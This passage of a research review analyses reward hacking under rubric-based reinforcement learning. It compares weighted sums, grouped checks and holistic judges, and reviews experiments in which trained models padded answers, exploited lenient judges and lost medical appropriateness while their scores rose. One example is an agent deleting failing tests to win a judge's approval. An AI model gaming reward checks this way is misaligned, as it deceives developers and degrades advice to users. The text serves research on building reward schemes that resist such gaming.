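Once the score is gamed, the weight that was perfect on untouched data is no better than ignoring the score. Refitting the weight to the gamed data gives 0.68 and removes most of the damage, but the best weight is lower still. Because 0.68 is the best fit to the current data, lowering it slightly hardly affects how well the rule uses those data, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative.

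The designer has to avoid raising the weight again. With a weight of 0.59, there is less gaming and the score becomes more trustworthy, so a regression on the new data would give a weight of 0.74. A developer who refits a rubric's weights after every round of training would adopt the higher weight and bring the gaming back.

Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value. Their advice can reverse if the designer cares enough about the ability that gaming takes, as a college might if students who are good at preparing for tests are also good at preparing for its courses. But the advice seems sensible for the coding agent's report. An agent can list the files it changed without working any more carefully, so that check should have less weight than past data suggest. A count of deleted files that a script takes from the log is harder to fake, so its weight should be reduced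 less.

### Keeping the weights secret

Another possible defence is not to tell the agent what counts. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who can't predict the questions have to learn the whole subject. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites American law schools as a case where openness led to gaming. A magazine published the weights behind its rankings, and some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

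Ederer and colleagues model a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know this but wants both done. If the employer announces how much each task pays, or even offers a choice of such contracts, at least some workers will neglect the task they find harder. The researchers propose that the employer commit to a coin toss to decide which task pays more, and keep the result hidden until the work is finished.

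Suppose that one task will pay 3 per unit of effort and the other 1, and a worker thinks each task is equally likely to be the one that pays more. Putting 10 units into a single task earns either 30 or 10, while putting 5 into each earns 20 for certain. Both plans pay 20 on average, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to split the effort, but a worker who cares only about the average doesn't. If one task is even slightly harder, the worker who cares only about the average does better by neglecting it.

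Secrecy also costs the employer money, because risk-averse workers want higher pay to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about having both tasks done.

The condition about risk is a serious problem for using this defence in training. Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains a model to maximise average reward, so the model behaves like the worker who doesn't mind risk. If a developer draws the weights at random for each attempt, the average reward is the same as if the weights were fixed at their averages. In practice this equivalence is only approximate, because some training methods rescale the rewards within each batch of attempts. Applying a pass mark to the randomly weighted score would also change the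 calculation. An agent already in use might be more cautious, especially if one failed check could end its task.

Hiding a rule can also make its results worse for the designer, because sensible responses to a known rule are easier to plan for than wrong guesses about a secret one. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the extra prediction error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which it is always positive. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), agents can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. This secrecy increases the designer's worst-case number of mistakes. Neither result means that secrecy always makes things worse for the designer.

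### What a weighted sum and a group of checks pay for

How much a model gains from improving on a particular check depends on the formula that combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which compares ways of combining checks in training, derives this for two formulas. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model's work satisfies check $i$. Under a weighted sum, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

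The second expression, the check's share of the total weight, is the gain in average reward per unit increase in $p_i$. It doesn't depend on how hard the check is or how the model does on the other checks. In medical advice, a reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance.

The alternative is to put the checks in a group with an all-must-pass rule. If the checks succeed or fail independently, then

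$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}] = \prod_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

The gain from improving on one check is now proportional to the chance that all the others pass. When a rubric has several groups of checks, each group's gain is also multiplied by its share of the total weight.

Take three checks with equal weights, two of which the model nearly always satisfies:

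| Check | Chance of success | Gain under the sum | Gain under the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First easy check | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second easy check | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Hard check | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Raising the chance of passing any one check by 0.1 adds about 0.033 to the average reward under the sum. Under the group, it adds 0.018 for an easy check and 0.081 for the hard one. If the hard check takes four times as much effort to improve, the same effort raises the reward more under the sum when spent on the easy checks. Under the group, it still raises the reward slightly more when spent on the hard check, because the gain there is 4.5 times as large.

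A weighted sum with weights of 2, 2 and 9 could provide the same relative incentives, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem would lead one to expect, but the designer would have to know in advance which check was hard. Those weights would also become wrong as the model improved. When the hard check reaches 0.9, the group rewards improvement on each of the three checks equally, at 0.81, whereas the sum still gives the most weight to a check that is no harder than the others.

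Grouping works poorly when the model is bad at everything. If all three chances were 0.1, improving on any one of them would gain only 0.01. Grouping can also give every attempt in a batch the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing attempts learns nothing from such a batch. In the table's example, an attempt satisfies the whole group about 16% of the time, so in a batch of eight there is a 24% chance that all eight fail. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put each rubric's checks into a single group, about two thirds of the batches had identical rewards.

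The checks may not be independent either. If satisfying the hard check tends to break an easy one, as when a thorough answer exceeds a length limit, the group rewards progress on the hard check less than the table shows. A more worrying problem is that both formulas reward the judge's "yes" whether or not the model has earned it. If the hard check is whether the tests pass, and the agent can get a "yes" by deleting the failing ones, the group gives it 0.81 for that too. Grouping prevents a model from making up for a missing decision with easy extras, but it also increases the reward for faking the decision.

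*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests these incentives without training a model, by making small edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum and lowered it by 0.3 when the same checks were in groups. A harmless paraphrase changed either reward by about one point, so judge noise could explain the 0.3-point drop but not the 7.3-point gain.

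Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the sum, so an answer could drop its main recommendation, mention one more item and still score higher. The grouped formula no longer rewarded padding, but it didn't penalize the omission more heavily. The same deletion lowered the score by just 0.8 points, possibly because most of the groups containing the advice had already failed on something else and had little reward left to lose.

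### Whether a holistic judge is harder to game

A holistic judge may be harder to game than a fixed formula because it can mark down padding or a suspicious shortcut that no rubric mentions. It also has no published weights for an agent to study, but this secrecy is a less convincing reason to expect it to resist gaming. Both Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan reject secrecy as a robust defence because outsiders can learn about a hidden rule from the decisions it produces.

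Training gives a model far more scores to learn from than are needed to detect a small bias in the judge. Suppose a judge gives long answers an extra 0.2 points out of 10, and its scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.25, as the holistic scores did for rewordings of travel plans for eight people. With about 300 scored long answers and 300 short ones, the difference would be twice its standard error. One pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each, as in the medical training by Gunjal and colleagues, produces 320,000 scores.

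Like random weights, weight drift provides little protection, because a model trained on average reward responds to the judge's average weight on each consideration. Drift adds noise, which slows learning but doesn't change the target. What the model learns therefore depends on the judge's typical policy, including its fixed biases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites evidence that overall judges tend to reward length and style, as well as work in which researchers reproduced this kind of gaming by deliberately giving judges biases.

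An agent already in use gets far fewer scores, so keeping the rubric secret should help more. But an agent that runs on the same language model as its judge could grade several drafts itself and submit the one it scored highest. The more closely its grades match the judge's, the less the secret rubric would hold it back.

The other part of the argument, that a holistic judge can respond to context, is stronger. If an answer doesn't say to call an ambulance, the judge may give it no credit for a reminder to drink water. The judge can also lower the score when an answer gets longer. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't cover rules that lower the score in this way, so it doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum could do as well. A formula can also make both adjustments, but someone has to group the relevant checks and write a penalty for padding. These advantages would remain even if the model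 had full information about how the judge worked, provided the judge applied its standards reliably and couldn't easily be fooled.

We can't tell from theory whether a given judge's biases are easier to exploit than the gaps in a given rubric. That depends on how much effort it takes to fake each cue, how often the judge notices, and how quickly training finds the easier way to score well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its derivation as an argument about which behaviour the reward favours, not as a proof that training will produce that behaviour. A model may never try a trick that would raise its score, in which case no update can reinforce it. Training runs that differ only in how they combine the same checks can measure what a model learns to do.

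## Training models against weighted sums and against whole-rubric scores

Two groups of researchers have each compared two rewards for training a model, keeping the model and the rubrics the same. One reward was a weighted sum, and the other was a single score from a judge that had read the whole rubric. The single score worked better in both experiments. But one group also found that training with either reward can make a model's answers worse while its test scores improve, and researchers disagree about the cause.

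### The first comparison

Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards: the rubric-free rating, the rubric-guided holistic rating, the weighted sum, a rating against a reference answer, and an equally weighted sum of a few general checks. The general checks, such as whether the answer was concise and free of errors, were the same for every prompt. The rubrics written for individual prompts averaged 7.5 checks.

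They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checks written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

The guided holistic rating did best overall. It beat the rubric-free rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so 31% could mean a rise from 20 points to about 26. The guided rating also beat the weighted sum, but Gunjal and colleagues don't say by how much in their text. They leave the choice between the two to developers, because a weighted sum is easier to interpret and control but its weights are hard to tune. The general checks did poorly, which they attribute to the checks missing what each prompt required.

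In a further test, they trained on part of HealthBench and measured the results on 1,000 other conversations:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Guided holistic rating, checks written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Guided holistic rating, checks written by people | 34.8% |
| Guided holistic rating, checks written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

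A reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the worst reward and the best. Much of a rubric's value in training may therefore come from its description of what a good answer contains, rather than from the method used to combine its checks.

Labels such as "essential" and "optional" didn't help either. A model trained with them scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for one trained without them. That fits Dawes's finding that the choice of checks matters more than their exact weights.

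Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge that supplied the reward. These are the scores of the models trained with each one:

| Judge | Guided holistic rating | Rating without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most, by 4.7 points, and barely helped the 14B judge. But with a rubric, the 7B judge produced a better model than judges two and four times its size, which suggests that these scores vary by a point or more by chance.

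A more serious weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored well in training and on the test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its questions have known answers.

### Coverage up, appropriateness down

For *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with 20 to 30 checks each. Doubao-mini judged the model's answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged them during testing. The researchers did three training runs for each reward, with different random seeds.

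They measured the results by coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses checks specific to each conversation. Appropriateness uses a separate set of physicians' checks, about two per conversation, that were not used in training. These checks test whether the answer makes the right decision for this person, for example whether it says clearly that they need emergency care.

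Besides the weighted sum and a holistic rating from 1 to 10, the researchers tried sorting each rubric's checks into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group passes only if every check in it passes. One version keeps the original wording. In the other, which they call ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group.

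For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 checks into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), examinations and tests (36), and clear communication (20). Grouping makes it harder for strengths in one area to offset failures in another, but doesn't prevent it. An answer that never sent this patient to hospital could still earn 174 of the 233 points, about 75%, from the other three groups.

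The table gives averages over the three runs for each reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Groups, rewritten (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Training against the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer looking only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement.

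With the same checks, the holistic rating recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness, and grouping the checks without rewording them recovered 32%. Both also raised coverage more than the weighted sum did. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, since the worst run with any of the three alternatives (31.9) scored higher than the best run with the weighted sum (28.4). But none of the three alternatives came close to the untrained model's appropriateness.

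One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' checks, one of which is that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long answer. The ProRubric model answered with 5,277 characters and passed both.

The researchers repeated the runs and scored the model every 50 updates. With the weighted sum, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 updates, and it ended at 23.8 after 300. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 updates but fell to 35.3 by the end, so grouping slowed the decline without stopping it.

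A model with twice as many parameters gave similar results. Its appropriateness score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the holistic rating.

All of these scores depend on a model's judgment. The researchers compared DeepSeek with physicians on HealthBench's own labelled answers, using a measure that penalizes both false passes and false failures and equals 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. The gap was widest on the checks about complex responses, where DeepSeek scored 0.45 and the physicians 0.57, which is a concern because training had made the answers so much longer. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, was far stricter, but its scores supported the same main conclusion. It gave the untrained model 33.7, the model trained on the weighted sum 14.4, and those trained on the three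 alternatives between 20.3 and 22.4.

### Length, weights and staying close to the original

The trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained ones, so the physicians' checks might simply penalize long answers. The researchers tested this by halving the length limit during training. They also tried better weights, tripling those of critical checks, removing those of formatting and duplicate checks, and penalizing needless tests. Third, they penalized the model for moving away from its untrained behavior, as developers often do to limit over-optimization.

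| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, medium penalty | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, medium penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
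| ProRubric, strong penalty | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but their control doesn't fully rule it out because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In this table, every model that wrote fewer than 5,000 characters scored at least 48 on appropriateness, and every model that wrote more scored below 28. Important advice may get lost beyond a certain length, which the shortened answers may still have exceeded.

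A different comparison is better evidence that length alone doesn't explain ProRubric's advantage. The researchers limited both trained models to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had DeepSeek compare the answers without a rubric. DeepSeek preferred the ProRubric model's medical answers to the weighted-sum model's in 83% of the pairs where it picked a winner consistently.

Adjusting the weights didn't help at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem suggests that suitable weights may exist, but these weren't suitable, even though they looked sensible and tripled the importance of the most critical checks. Reweighting also couldn't account for anything the rubric left out.

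With the strong penalty, the model trained on the weighted sum kept about a third of its gain in coverage and lost only 4.8 points of appropriateness, which many developers would prefer to the unpenalized result. The researchers therefore overstate slightly when they say that the penalty rescues the weighted sum only by stopping the model from learning. ProRubric with a medium penalty offers a better trade-off, gaining 3.9 points in coverage and losing 6.1 in appropriateness. Before running these tests, the researchers set a target for ProRubric's lead of at least 10 points under a weak penalty and 5 under the strong one. It led by 11.1 and 4.3, meeting the first target and missing the second.

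They also trained a model, without a reward, to imitate ready-made answers to prompts from the same collection. Each answer had the highest rubric score out of six candidates. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. So training with these prompts and rubrics doesn't inevitably make a model's answers less appropriate. Picking the best of six answers optimizes for the score far less than hundreds of updates do, though these answers may also have come from a better writer than a small model in training. However, imitation lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

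### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the training in three other fields. To compare the fields, they scored 200 answers in each on four general checks, which asked whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the person's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed this score:

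| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, the holistic rating beat the weighted sum by more than five points in all three runs. In science, neither the holistic rating nor grouping the original checks gained more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric gained 7.5. Changing how the checks combine was therefore not enough to match ProRubric in science, and rewriting them seems to have mattered too.

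The researchers link these differences to what each rubric rewards. A medical check often tests whether an answer mentions something, so a model can satisfy it by dropping in a name, while a science check may require a derivation. In an experiment on the untrained model's science answers, adding the name of a required item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But adding correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum in every field, by 10.8 to 22.7 points, so a model could still gain from saying more.

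This account doesn't explain the writing results, where unrequested material earned 18.9 points but training still improved the answers. The researchers leave this unexplained. The fields also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. For example, the science rubrics had 7.5 checks per question, while the others had 27 to 32.

Whether training harmed the science answers also depends on how the final judge weighs their strengths and flaws. When DeepSeek compared whole science answers without a rubric, it preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one in 262 of 300 pairs. When it scored the same models' answers on the four general checks, the trained model did worse, mainly because its answers contained so much unnecessary material. In its overall verdicts, DeepSeek let completeness make up for that. GPT-5.6-luna weighed these qualities differently and preferred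 the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

### The case against the rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that rubric training could produce worse answers, which they attributed to what the rubrics left out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on weighted sums only, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models then scored the trained model's answers with the same checks and formula, so any gap between the reward and the panel's score had to come from the training judge.

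Every 25 updates, they measured the share of newly passed checks that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges' most common mistake was to credit answers that met only half of a two-part requirement. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for discussing roughly the right topic. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine with the weak judge.

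The weak judge's mistakes eventually hurt the model. Its HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and then fell by a quarter of its gain. Gunjal and colleagues used the same weak judge, so similar mistakes probably affected some of their rewards.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect this kind of decline without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When that difference stopped shrinking, the panel's score was usually near its peak. But the difference only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric. If the rubric is the problem, a developer who follows this signal will keep training.

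A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Checks that an answer included some fact, warning or style carried 90.2% of the weight, and checks against errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second, while answers nearly tripled in length. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it could be misleading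 or bloated.

HealthBench, the test Gunjal and colleagues used, has the same imbalance to a lesser degree, with 76.1% of its weight on presence. This further weakens the first comparison, because the test would not have detected some of the damage their rubrics might have caused.

The evidence for the explanation is only correlational, and each setting had one training run. The "rubric-free" judges also had detailed instructions to rate five qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score, and to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That last standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model's short answers. Answers that satisfied more presence checks did contain more false claims, though the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

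### Formula or missing checks

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses its results to offer an alternative to this explanation. Combining the same checks differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine, which suggests that missing checks weren't the whole problem.

But the same experiments also support Mahmoud and colleagues. In one set of runs, the researchers added a single check to every medical rubric, which asked whether the answer dealt with the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight in the sum. These are the appropriateness scores:

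| Reward | Original checks | With the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the check to the weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping the original checks did. Adding it and switching to the holistic rating helped by 18.1 points, close to the total of the two separate gains, so each explanation seems to account for part of the loss. Together they don't account for all of it, because appropriateness was still 10 points below the untrained model's with both changes.

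The researchers don't count the extra check as part of ProRubric because it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' checks, which would give their method an unfair advantage in a comparison. But it is the right way to test whether the rubrics lacked something important. The check helped even though the judge applied it badly. DeepSeek reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the check and found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

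It's also doubtful that the experiments changed only the formula. A holistic judge can mark down padding that no check mentions, so its rating may make up for gaps in the rubric as well as combine its checks differently. The grouped rewards have a milder version of this problem. The judge gave one verdict on each group, rather than separate yes-or-no answers for a program to multiply, and its general impression of the answer could have influenced that verdict.

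In another variant, the judge could give each ProRubric group partial credit on a four-level scale. Appropriateness was 36.3, about the same as when every check in a group had to pass, so the strict rule doesn't seem to be what helped. With all the successful rewards, the judge considered several checks together, which moved some of the combining from the formula to the judge.

A cleaner experiment would collect a separate result for every check and have a program combine them, by a weighted sum in one run and by all-must-pass groups in another. Grouping would still help if its advantage came from the formula, but not if it came from the judge's freedom to look at the answer as a whole. Each run could be repeated with added checks against padding, errors and irrelevance, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

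The experiment should also vary the training judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used only Doubao-mini for training, and the model may have learned to exploit that judge's leniency. Before training, a related judge, Doubao-lite, passed the model's answers on 27.5% of the physicians' checks where DeepSeek failed them. After the model was trained on the weighted sum, Doubao-lite did so on about 45%. Some of the apparent damage from the formula could therefore come from the judge, especially since Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half.

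Developers can improve their rubrics while the dispute continues. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. Adding penalties has its own risk. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that penalizing a visible sign that a model was taking shortcuts at Google made the sign less informative.

### Over-optimizing a holistic judge

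Training on the holistic rating did less damage than training on the weighted sum, but the model over-optimized that rating too. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 34.9 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 36.7.

This failure was also harder to notice. Doubao-lite scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training, 77.8 after training on the holistic rating, and 69.8 after training on the weighted sum. A developer checking with a judge from the same family would have caught some of the damage from the weighted sum and none of the damage from the holistic rating. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) guards against this by grading every answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, though it warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth.

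A holistic rating may also help training for a reason unrelated to the quality of its judgments. Ten possible scores produce fewer ties between attempts than pass or fail, so the model has more differences to learn from. When ProRubric put all the checks into one pass-or-fail group, appropriateness was 36.9, level with the holistic rating, but coverage was 1.4 points lower. Zhang and colleagues found that finer ratings often led to better-trained models without consistently making the judge more accurate.

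There is less evidence about judges that have no rubric. The best-known results concern reward models, which also give a single score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues that found over-optimization of such models, both in reinforcement learning and when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many answers. The 2025 paper argues that a reward's accuracy on the very best answers matters most. A judge that is right about most ordinary answers can still mislead training if it can't tell an excellent answer from one that only looks excellent.

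*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that when an automatic optimizer used a language model's verdicts, imitating the judge's favored keywords was an easier way to score well than doing precise work. It also reports that several rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric did little to bring the judge's scores closer to experts'.

In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparison of rewards, the models trained on a rubric-free rating scored lowest. But a low final score could mean that the model learned little or that it learned the wrong things. Measuring appropriateness during such a run would show which had happened, and whether appropriateness falls as quickly as it did under the weighted sum, where it fell 20 points in the first 50 updates.

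## Training with other fixed formulas

In the medical experiments, training on a weighted sum did more damage than training on a holistic rating. The problem may be that particular formula rather than combining checks by a fixed rule. In 2026, six groups trained open models with other fixed rules, most of which keep the sum but change what goes into it.

### Credit that depends on another check

A sum gives credit for each check separately, even when passing one means little without passing another. For example, if a coding agent must name the cause of a bug and explain how its repair removes that cause, it can name the wrong cause and still earn points for a plausible explanation.

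Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, withhold some of that credit. In their method, GEAR, a language model reads the request and the rubric before it has seen any answer, and draws a graph of which checks depend on which. The judge's score $p_i$ for a check then becomes

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_j \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\hat{q}_j$ is the adjusted score of prerequisite $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if that prerequisite fails completely. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the check applies only when the other holds, as with a penalty for omitting a warning about uncertainty, which matters only if the answer gives medical advice. The adjusted scores go into the usual weighted sum.

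Suppose the judge gives the explanation 0.9 and the cause 0.4, the explanation depends strongly on the cause, and the two have equal weights. Under GEAR, the explanation keeps 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 of its score, so the total falls from 0.65 to 0.43. A hard gate that gives the explanation no credit until the cause reaches 0.5 would lower the total to 0.20. If the judge had given the cause 0.6, the total would be 0.75 with the gate and 0.61 with GEAR. GEAR is therefore much less sensitive to changes in the judge's score around the cut-off.

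Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs per formula. These are the average test scores:

| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with prerequisites written into the checks | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The judge scored every check and a program did all the combining, so this is close to the clean comparison that the medical experiments lacked. It suggests that awarding unsupported credit is a fault of the sum and that a better formula can fix it. But the formula needs the right graph. The proper graph gave a medical score of 62.9, while randomly rewired links gave 55.8, slightly below the sum's 56.7.

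In the third row, the judge does part of the combining itself, because it has to consider the prerequisite whenever it answers the dependent check. This produced a little over half of GEAR's gain, so here a formula combined the checks better than the judge did.

These scores mostly measure how well the answers satisfy rubrics like those used in training. In the medical experiments, that kind of score rose while the answers got worse. In blind comparisons, people did prefer GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically correct, and they didn't compare GEAR's answers with the untrained model's.

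The method also withholds credit that an answer has earned. When human annotators said the prerequisite was met, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent credit and the hard gate kept 23%. Linking a penalty to a prerequisite could also create a loophole, because failing the prerequisite then shrinks the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a model that incurs it gains by failing the prerequisite too.

### Stated weights and real ones

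Instead of just answering "yes" or "no", a judge can report how much more probable it finds "yes" than "no". Suppose three checks have equal weights, and the judge gives +6 for a pass or −6 for a fail on formatting, but only +2 or −2 on each of two checks of substance. An answer that passes both checks of substance but fails on formatting then totals −2, which is lower than the +2 for an answer that passes only the formatting check.

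Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a check's gain as the average score of answers that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. A check's real influence is its weight times its gain, so checks with the same weight can differ in influence, even when the judge only says "yes" or "no". If the judge says "yes" to 90% of the answers that satisfy a check and 10% of those that don't, the gain is 0.8. If it says "yes" to 60% and 40%, the gain is 0.2, and the check has a quarter of the influence at the same weight.

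Rescaling the scores until all the gains are equal, the obvious repair, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the total ranked 70.3% of answer groups entirely correctly, down from 75.3% without rescaling. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell which answers satisfy the check, so enlarging those scores also enlarges its mistakes.

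The paper's own method clips extreme scores. It splits all the scores for one prompt's answers into a low and a high cluster, then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median and lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that one. In the example the medians are −2 and +2, so the better answer now wins with a total of +2 against −2. Clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%.

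Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 checks each, using a larger model as the judge. A separate critic model graded the results. Training raised the model's grade from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. These gaps are far larger than the variation between the three runs of each method. But no run used plain yes-or-no answers, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping beats an ordinary checklist.

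### Moving weight to unmet checks

Because fixed weights become outdated as a model improves, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, recalculate them for every batch of answers:

$$w'_k \propto w_k\,(1-P_k)^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the check's original weight, and $P_k$ is the average score on the check as a share of the maximum, weighted toward the highest-rewarded answers. A tiny constant, omitted here, keeps the weights above zero. If two checks start with equal weights and $P_k$ is 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other, the check with the lower score gets 36 times the weight of the other.

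The table gives average scores on six benchmarks. Under the veto rule, failing a hard requirement overrides everything else, and the minimum-score rule emphasises each answer's weakest check.

| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
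| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Recalculating the weights during training raised scores, though the choice of starting weights hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.6 on the four general benchmarks with Focal Reward. When Huang and colleagues froze the weights after first calculating them, it averaged 46.0, about the same as with equal weights. Focal Reward also reduced padding but didn't eliminate it. Training with Focal Reward made this model's answers to general prompts 2.3 times as long, compared with 2.9 times for fixed weights.

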